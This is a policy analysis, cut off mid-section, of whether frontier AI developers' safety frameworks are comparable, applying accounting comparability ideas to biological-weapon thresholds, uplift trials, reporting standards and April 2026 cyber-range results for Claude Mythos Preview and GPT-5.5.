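# Whether shared templates make AI developers' safety commitments comparable

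## What safety frameworks contain and what comparability means

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company sets out how it tests its most capable AI models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do about the results. These policies are published by frontier developers, the firms whose general-purpose models match or exceed the most advanced in existence. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, and several other firms have similar policies. The documents share many headings, but it is much less clear whether an outsider can compare two of them and tell which company has promised more, or whether both companies would treat the same model in the same way. Accountants have worked for decades on the very similar problem of making company reports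 comparable.

There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. Regulators have used the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts these thresholds with developers' own frameworks, which are based on what a model can do.

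METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. By March 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR left out documents from IBM and Samsung that it called similar, so deciding what counts as a framework takes some judgment.) Legislation in California and the European Union increasingly requires large developers to have a framework, but most of the early ones were voluntary, and companies had their own reasons for publishing them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of these companies. Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem, and Google DeepMind states that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels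 of protection. If one firm withholds a dangerous model and a rival releases an equally dangerous one a month later, the public has gained very little. On that reasoning, competitors are part of a framework's audience and need to be able to work out what it commits its publisher to.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United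 Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

The pledge has eight numbered paragraphs (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents). Signatories will assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training (paragraph I). They will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated (II), explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds (III), and set out what they will do if a model meets or exceeds one (IV). In the extreme case, they will not develop or deploy the model. The remaining paragraphs cover continued investment in these commitments, internal accountability, public transparency, and how, "if at all", outsiders help judge the framework and the company's adherence to it.

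A company that works through that list ends up with a document under roughly the same headings as everybody else's. Companies also imitated one another, which made their documents more alike. In 2024, METR had already found a set of shared elements in the three frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When it reviewed nine newer frameworks the following year, most of them contained most of those elements.

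Paragraph II leaves each company to set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". The company should explain how it chose them and give examples of situations that would be intolerable. Under a closing note, thresholds may be based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. One signatory can therefore set its threshold at a skill the model has, another at an expected number of deaths and another at the failure of a protective measure, and all of them will have kept the pledge. The note also says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it does not specify who should be able to do so. Paragraph VII allows companies to withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or would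 reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

There were reasonable arguments for leaving this open. The signatories cited the evolving science, and in 2024 nobody had a well-tested way of determining how much biological knowledge in a model is too much. A number set too early might have been the wrong one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *International AI Safety Report* that variety among frameworks creates coordination problems but may also show over time which approaches work best.

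Some of those who welcomed the pledge expected more of it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety, which requires that the public can compare them. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked for thresholds that are "interoperable". Governments at the summit seem to have seen the gap too, because 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, in July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still found company thresholds so different that third parties had difficulty comparing them or verifying that a model had crossed one. A newer American pledge focuses on checking. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*,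 reported in September 2026 that six companies had signed a plan centred on independent audits and internal controls.

### Four layers of a framework

A safety framework can be divided into four layers: the heading, the wording of the threshold, the test for whether a model has crossed it, and the consequence of crossing. Two frameworks can agree on one layer and differ on another.

The heading is the title of the slot, such as "capability thresholds" or "conditions for halting deployment". It shows the reader where to look and that the company has written something on the subject, but almost nothing else.

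Frameworks with the same headings can still word their thresholds differently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* defines a threshold as a point set in advance above which people consider extra mitigation necessary. In the early 2025 versions that METR excerpts, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, would act when a model's capabilities "could facilitate" biological threats. Meta set its critical threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. Read literally, Meta's wording sets a much higher bar, since even a textbook could facilitate a threat without uniquely enabling it. But the wording differs partly because Meta would stop development at its critical threshold, while G42 would strengthen its safeguards. Microsoft described low, medium, high and critical risk qualitatively and defended this approach as more flexible. xAI's draft relied on benchmark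 scores.

Even identically worded thresholds can differ, because many concern uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it, and uplift depends on what they are assumed to use instead. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frameworks compare a new model with AI that is already available, rather than with people working without AI. With that baseline, the capability needed to reach the threshold rises whenever somebody releases a stronger model, and a company can keep reporting small increments while the total uplift grows. The paper also notes that companies often fail to specify which attacker they have in mind. This matters because help that greatly improves a novice's chances may be useless to an expert, and the reverse also happens.

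The test, or evaluation, determines whether a model counts as having the ability the wording describes. Its result depends on the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the computing power available, and the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability, which the field calls elicitation. METR lists full elicitation among its common elements, but the companies commit only to an intention, and two testers with the same intention can spend very different sums. The tests are also often internal and proprietary, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so outsiders see the company's verdict but little of the evidence for it.

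The last layer is the consequence of reaching a threshold. OpenAI's first framework had a fairly strict rule. The company could deploy a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. Amazon's development teams were to apply "appropriate safeguards" to a model that crossed a critical threshold. An outsider who knows the score can check a release against OpenAI's rule, but checking one against Amazon's would first require agreement on what is appropriate. Bengio and colleagues observe that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to real-world harm, so the level of risk a company will accept has to be inferred from its response, such as delaying a release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that frameworks vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability, and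 notes that no standardised external audits exist.

### Comparability, consistency and uniformity

Accounting has a settled vocabulary for comparability. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets American accounting standards, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets the standards most other countries use. Both base their standards on a conceptual framework, a statement of what financial reports are for, and the two frameworks share a passage on comparability. The paragraphs in FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) match word for word those in HKICPA's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2022), the Hong Kong accountancy institute's edition of the IASB text.

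On this definition, comparability is what lets users identify and understand similarities and differences among items. It requires at least two items, so a single report can't be comparable on its own. The test is that "like things must look alike and different things must look different", though people tend to forget the second requirement.

Consistency is the use of the same methods for the same items. FASB applies the word both to one company over several periods and to several companies in one period. The first sense is worth keeping for AI because companies revise their frameworks often. A developer that runs the same test on every model it builds is consistent, and its reports allow a fair comparison between this year's model and last year's, but they may be useless for comparing its models with another developer's. The standard setters treat consistency as one way to reach the goal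 of comparability.

The IASB staff paper *Comparability of disclosures* (2015) describes uniformity as standardisation that ignores warranted differences, and warns that it can give a misleading impression of comparability. Its example is an airline's "aircraft". Every airline can report its planes under that label, but some carry freight and others passengers, their routes vary in length, and their planes wear out at different rates. In another example, media companies reported "programming assets" without always explaining whether the figure included inventories, so the staff could not always tell whether the same label covered the same items.

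The paper also records a disagreement relevant to safety frameworks. Some users of financial accounts think flexibility in the rules is the problem. Others think companies can use different methods without harm, provided that each discloses enough for a reader to see what it did and adjust for it. The conceptual framework is closer to the first view, since it states that permitting alternative methods for the same event diminishes comparability, but it also states that appropriate disclosures "may partially compensate". For AI, the second view would mean that developers could keep their own tests if they published the settings. That would help only to the extent that readers could make the adjustment. A trained analyst can often adjust for two ways of valuing warehouse stock, but it is hard to see how anyone could adjust for differences between safety tests when the questions are secret.

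FASB also ranks comparability below relevance and faithful representation. Comparability only improves information that is already relevant and faithful to what it describes, so if ten developers used the same bad test, their results would be comparable but still worthless.

### A measure of comparability

De Franco, Kothari and Verdi (2011), in *The Benefits of Financial Statement Comparability*, made the definition measurable. They treat a company's accounting system as a mapping from economic events to financial statements. Two firms have comparable accounting if they would produce similar reports given the same events. Because two firms never experience the same events, the researchers estimate each firm's mapping and apply both mappings to the same events.

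They begin by fitting a straight line to each firm's last 16 quarters:

Earnings = a + b × Return + error

Earnings are the quarter's net income before extraordinary items, divided by the firm's market value at the start of the quarter. Return is the firm's stock return over the quarter, a proxy for the net effect of everything that happened to the firm. The slope b measures how strongly news about the firm is reflected in that quarter's reported profit. The intercept a is the predicted earnings when the return is zero.

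Next they take the returns of one firm, i, and put them through both lines, firm i's own and that of another firm, j, in the same industry. That gives two predicted earnings figures for each quarter, one under each firm's accounting, with the events held constant. Comparability is the average absolute gap between the two predictions over the 16 quarters, with a minus sign in front so that a higher score means more comparable accounting:

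Comparability(i, j) = −(1/16) × the sum over 16 quarters of |(aᵢ + bᵢ × Returnᵢ) − (aⱼ + bⱼ × Returnᵢ)|

The best possible score is zero. In an invented example covering one quarter, firm i has an intercept of 0.01 and a slope of 0.10, firm j has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.05, and firm i's stock returned 8 per cent. Firm i's line predicts earnings of 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.018. For the same return, firm j's line predicts 0 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. The gap is 0.014, or 1.4 per cent of market value.

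Suppose the stock fell by 20 per cent in the next quarter. Firm i's line gives 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, and firm j's line also gives −0.01. The gap is zero, although the two accounting systems are as different as before. The measure needs several quarters because different systems can give the same result for a single event.

Across 635,777 random pairs of firms from 2005, the median gap was 2.7 per cent of market value. On average, banks were closer to other banks than to manufacturers, as they should be.

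The measure is based only on results, not on stated methods. De Franco and colleagues defend this with the example of two firms that value their inventories by different rules. When prices and inventory levels hold steady, both rules give the same profit, so the difference does not affect someone reading the accounts. Someone comparing the firms' policy manuals would still count the different rules, and comparing safety frameworks by their headings works the same way.

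The study tested whether comparability in this sense helps stock analysts, who forecast company earnings. It first used 1,000 hand-collected analysts' reports to check that the score tracks what analysts themselves regard as comparable. When the score rose by one standard deviation, the chance that an analyst would pick a given firm as a benchmark rose from 50 to 55 per cent, a real but modest effect. At the level of the whole firm, the same rise was associated with coverage by about half an analyst more, an increase of 10 per cent for the median firm. Forecasts were also about 23 per cent more accurate, and different analysts' forecasts for the same firm were 27 per cent less spread out.

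These are associations, and the paper acknowledges that some unmeasured trait, such as how innovative a firm is, could make its accounts unusual and also make its future hard to predict. Causation could also run the other way, if analysts press the firms they follow to adopt more comparable methods. The straight lines also fit loosely, since stock returns explained on average only 12 per cent of the variation in a firm's earnings.

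Analysts' errors about two firms were also more alike when the firms' accounting was more comparable. The paper suggests this is because both firms might keep the same kind of liability off the balance sheet, or fail to write down assets at the same time, so a reader who trusts the comparison would be wrong about both. A safety test shared by every developer would carry the same danger.

### Carrying the idea over to AI

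Under a safety framework, a developer uses its own wording of a threshold and its own test to judge whether a model has reached that threshold. Two frameworks are comparable if the same model would get the same verdict under both.

Suppose two developers have identical models, and their frameworks define a threshold under the same heading and in the same words. A model reaches the threshold if it can complete a certain dangerous task without human help more often than not. On any one attempt, the model succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The first developer has the computing budget for one attempt per trial, so its model succeeds in 10 per cent of trials and the company publishes the verdict "not reached". The second has the budget for ten attempts per trial and counts a trial as a success if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, its model succeeds in about 65 per cent of trials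 (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the verdict is "reached". The second developer must now add safeguards, while the first may go ahead.

Different models can also produce the same reported result. Suppose the first developer's model succeeds on 55 per cent of single attempts and the second's on only 7 per cent. Ten attempts raise the weaker model's success rate to about 52 per cent. Both companies announce "reached", and a reader cannot tell that one model is nearly eight times as reliable as the other on a single attempt. Each developer may have tested consistently for years, using its own attempt budget. Shared wording in their frameworks would not have helped, because the difference lies in how many attempts each test allows. *Global Comparability in Financial Reporting* makes a similar point about accounting, where comparability depends on a common set of standards and especially on what those standards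 require about measurement.

The analogy is weak because AI has no public data series equivalent to stock prices. De Franco and his colleagues could hold events constant because every listed firm has a stock price, which outsiders set and anyone can look up. AI developers often produce benchmark scores themselves, with their own tools and budgets, so the scores are already a product of the mapping under examination. Training computation is closer to an independent input, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The accounting study also fitted its lines on 71,295 firm-years, whereas AI has a dozen or two frameworks, a handful of major models a year, and verdicts that are mostly yes or no.

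Two AI developers could in principle run their tests on the same model, which would directly measure how differently they assess it. Researchers can't put two companies through the same year, so they need a stand-in such as the stock price. But developers guard the files of their best models, partly because their own frameworks call for it. Using a downloadable model would avoid that problem, but the developers would still have to run their private tests on it and publish the results, or give the tests to someone who would.

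## The biological weapons threshold at three companies

Biology should be one of the easier areas in which to compare safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a similarly worded threshold for a model that helps relatively unskilled or poorly equipped people with biological or chemical weapons. Anterola and colleagues compared the three thresholds in July 2026 and found that they converge on one general meaning, though they call the convergence only textual. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold, for help to experts or help with new kinds of weapon, but Google DeepMind has published no equivalent.

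### The wording

The table breaks the lower threshold into its parts. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind ("CBRN uplift level 1") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a first degree in science or engineering | "Novice" actors | Actors with low to medium resources |
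| Compared with what | Not stated | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | "Reference scenarios" |
| What kind of help | Significant help to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Meaningful assistance to create one | Uplift |
| How much harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | A known biological or chemical threat, with no scale given | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

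Anthropic and OpenAI describe the person a model might help by their knowledge, while Google DeepMind describes them by their resources. A trained virologist working alone on a small budget has few resources but is not a novice, while a wealthy group with no scientists has ample resources but little expertise. A model that helped only the virologist could therefore meet Google DeepMind's threshold as worded but not OpenAI's. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless think Google DeepMind's phrase implies a level of expertise similar to the other companies', and Google DeepMind may well have meant that.

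The harm clauses differ more. Expected harm is the chance of an attack succeeding multiplied by the damage it would do, so Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how likely success was without the AI's help. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, some depending mainly on information and others on physical work, with which a chatbot helps much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice gets the planning right half the time and the physical work right once in 10,000 attempts. The overall chance is 1 in 20,000. A model that makes the planning certain to succeed doubles that to 1 in 10,000, which looks like meaningful assistance, OpenAI's test. Google DeepMind's test depends on the added harm, which is one extra success in every 20,000 attempts multiplied by the damage from each success. Whether that is "severe" depends on the likely death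 toll and on how many people try.

The baselines also differ. OpenAI's is fixed at 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Anthropic gives none for its lower threshold, but for its upper one it imagines a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Suppose that 10 people in 100 can complete some task with the tools of 2021, 15 with the best models of 2023 and 27 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 2.7 times on the first baseline and 1.8 times on the second, so a company that worries at a factor of two would be concerned only if it used the 2021 baseline.

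Both baselines are at least fixed to a date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body that all three companies belong to, contrasts fixed baselines with moving ones, which rise as stronger models come out and so allow what the Forum calls "risk creep". Fixed baselines give a clear benchmark but could hold a careful developer back while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. They also stop being useful for comparing new models once models in general are well past the tools of 2021, because every new model then crosses the threshold.

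Anthropic's lower threshold has the same core wording in version 3.4 as in version 3.2, which Anterola and colleagues compared, but its upper threshold has changed. The old text covered models able to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the report on abilities and safety published with the model, Anthropic conceded that many models already gave such help on a literal reading of the text. It added that this reading missed the risk it had in mind, and that it would probably revise the text. It did so in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). A model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could do without one of a few hundred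 world-leading specialists.

Anthropic regards this change as a clarification and holds that its earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold apply equally well to the new one. That fairly describes how the company had been applying the rule. But an outsider with only the text would have judged several models to be over the threshold in April and under it in June, though the models had not changed. Anterola and colleagues published their comparison on 20 July, after two newer versions of the policy had taken effect.

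### The verdicts

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help described in its lower threshold. Anthropic presented the step as provisional and precautionary. Later that year, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High, although it said it did not have definitive evidence that the model met its High threshold. In November 2025 Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro and concluded that it did not reach chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift level 1.

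"Treated as High" covers both models that have crossed the threshold and models for which the company could not rule this out. Google DeepMind's "not reached" could reflect a weaker model, a stricter definition of harm, or less inclination to treat mixed evidence as reaching the threshold. The verdicts therefore don't establish that two of the models are dangerous and the third is safer. Finding out why the verdicts differ would require the same tests on all three models and the same rule for handling doubt.

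OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their precautionary verdicts. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026, and by then it was presenting its biological and chemical tests as a way to rule out the next level, Critical. That same month, Anthropic kept Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview above its lower threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 again treats the model "conservatively" as above the lower threshold and judges it below the upper one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reaches the same two verdicts. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the upper threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

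Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everybody, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or security can apply for Mythos. The same model can therefore reach users under two levels of protection, and a reader can't tell from the verdict on the model which level applies.

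Anthropic's commitments for models that cross the threshold have become looser on paper. Its current policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. For the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, including automatic filters on conversations, vetting of users who want an exemption from the filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against model theft. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

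With those protections already in place, the lower verdict matters less to Anthropic than it did. The company's system cards warn that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when it already has the matching safeguards. This is sensible for safety, since the time is probably better spent improving a filter than refining a verdict that wouldn't change anything, but it makes the verdict less informative to outsiders.

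Anthropic also acknowledged in the Opus 4.7 card that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold", and the Mythos 5.1 card has a similar sentence. If the company that wrote the threshold and ran the tests can't say with confidence whether its own model passes, a reader is unlikely to be able to compare that model reliably with a competitor's.

### The tests behind the verdicts

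Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy specified in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. The current version requires arguments instead of fixed tests, because Anthropic says it cannot give highly specific detail ahead of time at this point in AI's rapid development. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough.

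Anthropic has used the same three automated tests for the lower threshold on several recent models, and describes them in the card for Claude Opus 5. The first is a pair of long virology exercises built with outside partners, and Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 on either "notable". The second checks whether a model can get past the screening that synthetic DNA suppliers apply to orders. The third is the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety. It consists of multiple-choice questions with images, and human experts average 0.221 on it.

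The Virology Capabilities Test is the companies' closest thing to a common measure, since OpenAI has also tested its models on virology questions from SecureBio. Only Anthropic used the long exercises, the trials with human participants and most of the expert reviews. The test is useful because it is shared and has a published human score, but it no longer distinguishes between models near the threshold. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, about twice the expert average, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Scores so far above the expert average mainly confirm that current models know a great deal of virology.

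Small differences in scores on this test mean very little. When Anthropic updated its version to suit newer models, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order even though Anthropic gave both models the same questions each time. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is surely right. A gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, tested by different staff with different software, should not be considered meaningful either.

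Anthropic's DNA screening test kept the label "high concern" but changed its meaning between two model cards. In the Opus 5 card, it meant that a model got past every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In the later Mythos 5.1 card, it meant meeting all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method, a much harder standard. An accountant would call this change a lapse in consistency, and it affects comparisons between two models from the same company. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether the designs would work.

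The scores don't determine the verdict either. Opus 4.8 fell short of the notable level on one long exercise (0.77) and passed it on the other (0.89), and Anthropic applied the strong safeguards anyway. Anthropic also had to decide whether Opus 5 was as capable as Mythos 5, which it had tested more extensively. The automated scores were similar, but Anthropic placed Opus 5 lower, partly because of a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 harmless proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17, unranked, and the other delivered none and produced no output for its last eight hours. Anthropic says it has not repeated the experiment at scale. The experiment may well be better evidence about real research than any multiple-choice test, but no outsider could have predicted that Anthropic would take it into account, or how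 much weight it would carry.

Expert opinion also varies. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the help saves an expert meaningful time. With panels this small, choosing a different chemist could change the results considerably.

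### Trials with human participants

Uplift is how much a model helps people, so the most direct test is to give the model to some people but not others and compare their work. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers as of July 2025 and reports one such trial on acquiring biological weapons, at Anthropic. It reports none at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

In that trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The group using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group. This trial concerned the lower threshold, and its result was one reason for the precautionary verdict of May 2025.

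Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a second trial, on virology. People using Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without a model, and people using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had set 2 as the level that would signal concern. These figures relate to the upper threshold at the time, which would have required the next safety level, ASL-4, so they aren't evidence that either model was below the lower threshold. Opus 4's uplift was about 2.5 in the first trial and 1.82 in this one. Uplift depends on the task and the marking scheme as well as the model, so a figure like "two times" can't be interpreted without knowing which trial it came from.

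With groups this small, chance is enough to explain why a result of 1.97 fell just below the line of 2, though students of company accounts have learned to be suspicious of figures that land just on the convenient side of a target. Anthropic gave no intervals for the two ratios, but an invented example shows roughly how wide they might be. If each group had ten people, with average scores of 30 and 59 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in both, the ratio would be 1.97. The standard error of each average would be 15/√10, or about 4.7 points, which is 16 per cent of the lower average and 8 per cent of the higher. Combining these (the square root of 0.16² + 0.08²) gives an error of about 18 per cent on the ratio, and a 95 per cent interval from roughly 1.3 to 2.7. No one could distinguish 1.97 from 2, or from 1.82, with a trial like that, so a company that treated 2 as a sharp line would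 be letting chance decide which side a result fell on.

Anthropic did not later treat the level of 2 from the Opus 4.5 system card as its line. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, records average scores in a further virology trial ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the best arm, which used Mythos Preview as an agent. The best score was about 2.5 times the control score, but Anthropic still judged the model to be below the upper threshold, citing its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgment. The trials may have differed in ways that make the old level inapplicable, and Anthropic's judgment may be correct. Still, a reader who had relied on that level would have expected a different judgment.

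### A laboratory trial with novices

A person can write an excellent plan and still fail to carry it out in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

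This trial is probably the best public evidence on novices doing physical work, and it should lower confidence that a model with a high score on virology questions can turn a beginner into a competent technician. It doesn't show that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a drop of about a quarter and more than a doubling.

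The result also doesn't establish whether the models crossed any of the three companies' thresholds. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, but the control group had the internet of 2025. Anthropic's threshold includes people with a science degree and covers obtaining and deploying a weapon as well as making one. Google DeepMind would need an estimate of extra expected harm, and a success rate on laboratory tasks is only one input to that estimate. The models are also more than a year old. If Anthropic had had the result in May 2025, it could reasonably have argued that Opus 4 was below the threshold, or that a trial with such a wide interval didn't justify relaxing a precaution.

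The trial is relevant to what the companies' own tests leave out. Anterola and colleagues observe that most existing evaluations focus on the informational stages of an attack, and that there are no agreed AI tests for the later, more physical stages. Their attempt to derive a common biological floor therefore produced a list of missing evidence instead of a number. Anthropic has said it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and rarely write down.

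### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

Even if the companies keep their own thresholds and tests, they could report them in the same way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for this, developed with advice from experts in government, universities, civil society and the AI companies. The name stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. The standard includes a three-page template, and its first version focuses on chemical and biological benchmarks.

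STREAM asks a developer to explain which threat a test is relevant to and what score would be concerning. The developer should describe how the test was built and marked, which version of the model took it, whether safeguards were switched off, and what was done to draw out the model's full ability. It should report results with a measure of uncertainty and either a human baseline, including who the humans were, or a reason for not having one. It should also explain how the results led to its conclusion about the model.

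Reports like that would make much of the trouble described above easier to handle. A reader could see that two scores on the Virology Capabilities Test came from different versions of the software, or that one company had reported its best result across several versions of a model (as Anthropic did for Opus 5) while another had tested only the final one. If the 1.97 had been reported with an interval, people would not have read anything into the 0.03 difference from 2. Readers can often adjust for differences in method when this much is disclosed, as some users of company accounts prefer to do.

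The adjustment works for scores but much less well for verdicts. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic both followed STREAM fully and reported 0.58 on the same version of the same test. The reader would know that the two models are about equally good at virology questions. To reach a verdict, OpenAI would still have to estimate what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the help is "significant" and the possible damage "catastrophic". STREAM would require each company to write down that reasoning, so a critic could see exactly where they differ, but it could not make them reason the same way. It also applies least to the small human trials and expert panels on which Anthropic's closest decisions have depended.

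## Cyber capability in April 2026 and the companies' different triggers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put both through the same simulated attack on a company network, whereas in biology the companies mostly ran different tests on different models. Both models completed the attack at least once, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely, with filters, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, even though Anthropic's safety framework had no cyber threshold. This is probably the nearest thing to a natural experiment on comparability, though it includes no Google DeepMind model.

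### The simulated network

The network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a set of connected computers built for practising attacks. The attacker starts with access to the network and must take full control of it in 32 steps, moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. The weaknesses are ordinary ones, such as unpatched software, badly configured systems and reused passwords. The difficulty is finding them and using them in the right order, which tests of a single skill don't measure.

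The range is easier than a real target in some ways. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that nobody defends the network and that there is no penalty for setting off a security alert. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

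Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

### How far apart the two models were

Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Mythos Preview's observed success rate is three times as high, but ten attempts per model are too few to estimate either rate precisely. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for 2 in 10 runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. A model with a true success rate of 3 per cent would rarely complete the range two or more times in ten attempts, and one with a rate of 56 per cent would rarely complete it two or fewer times. The interval for 6 in 10 runs from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the two intervals overlap considerably.

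Fisher's exact test directly assesses whether two rates differ, which overlapping intervals don't settle. The two models together completed 8 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 2 and 6 would occur by chance about 17 per cent of the time (p = 0.17). Researchers conventionally require a figure below 5 per cent before calling a difference established. Mythos Preview may well be the better attacker, but this result is weak evidence for it.

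The pairing has another problem, which is that the two figures seem to come from different rounds of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the range once in ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave GPT-5.5 3 in 10 and gave 6 in 10 to a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved version of the same model. The published pairs look like this:

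| Scores published | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, April 2026 | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 (first version) | 0.58 |
| AISI's update, May 2026 | 3 in 10 | 6 in 10 (newer version) | 0.37 |
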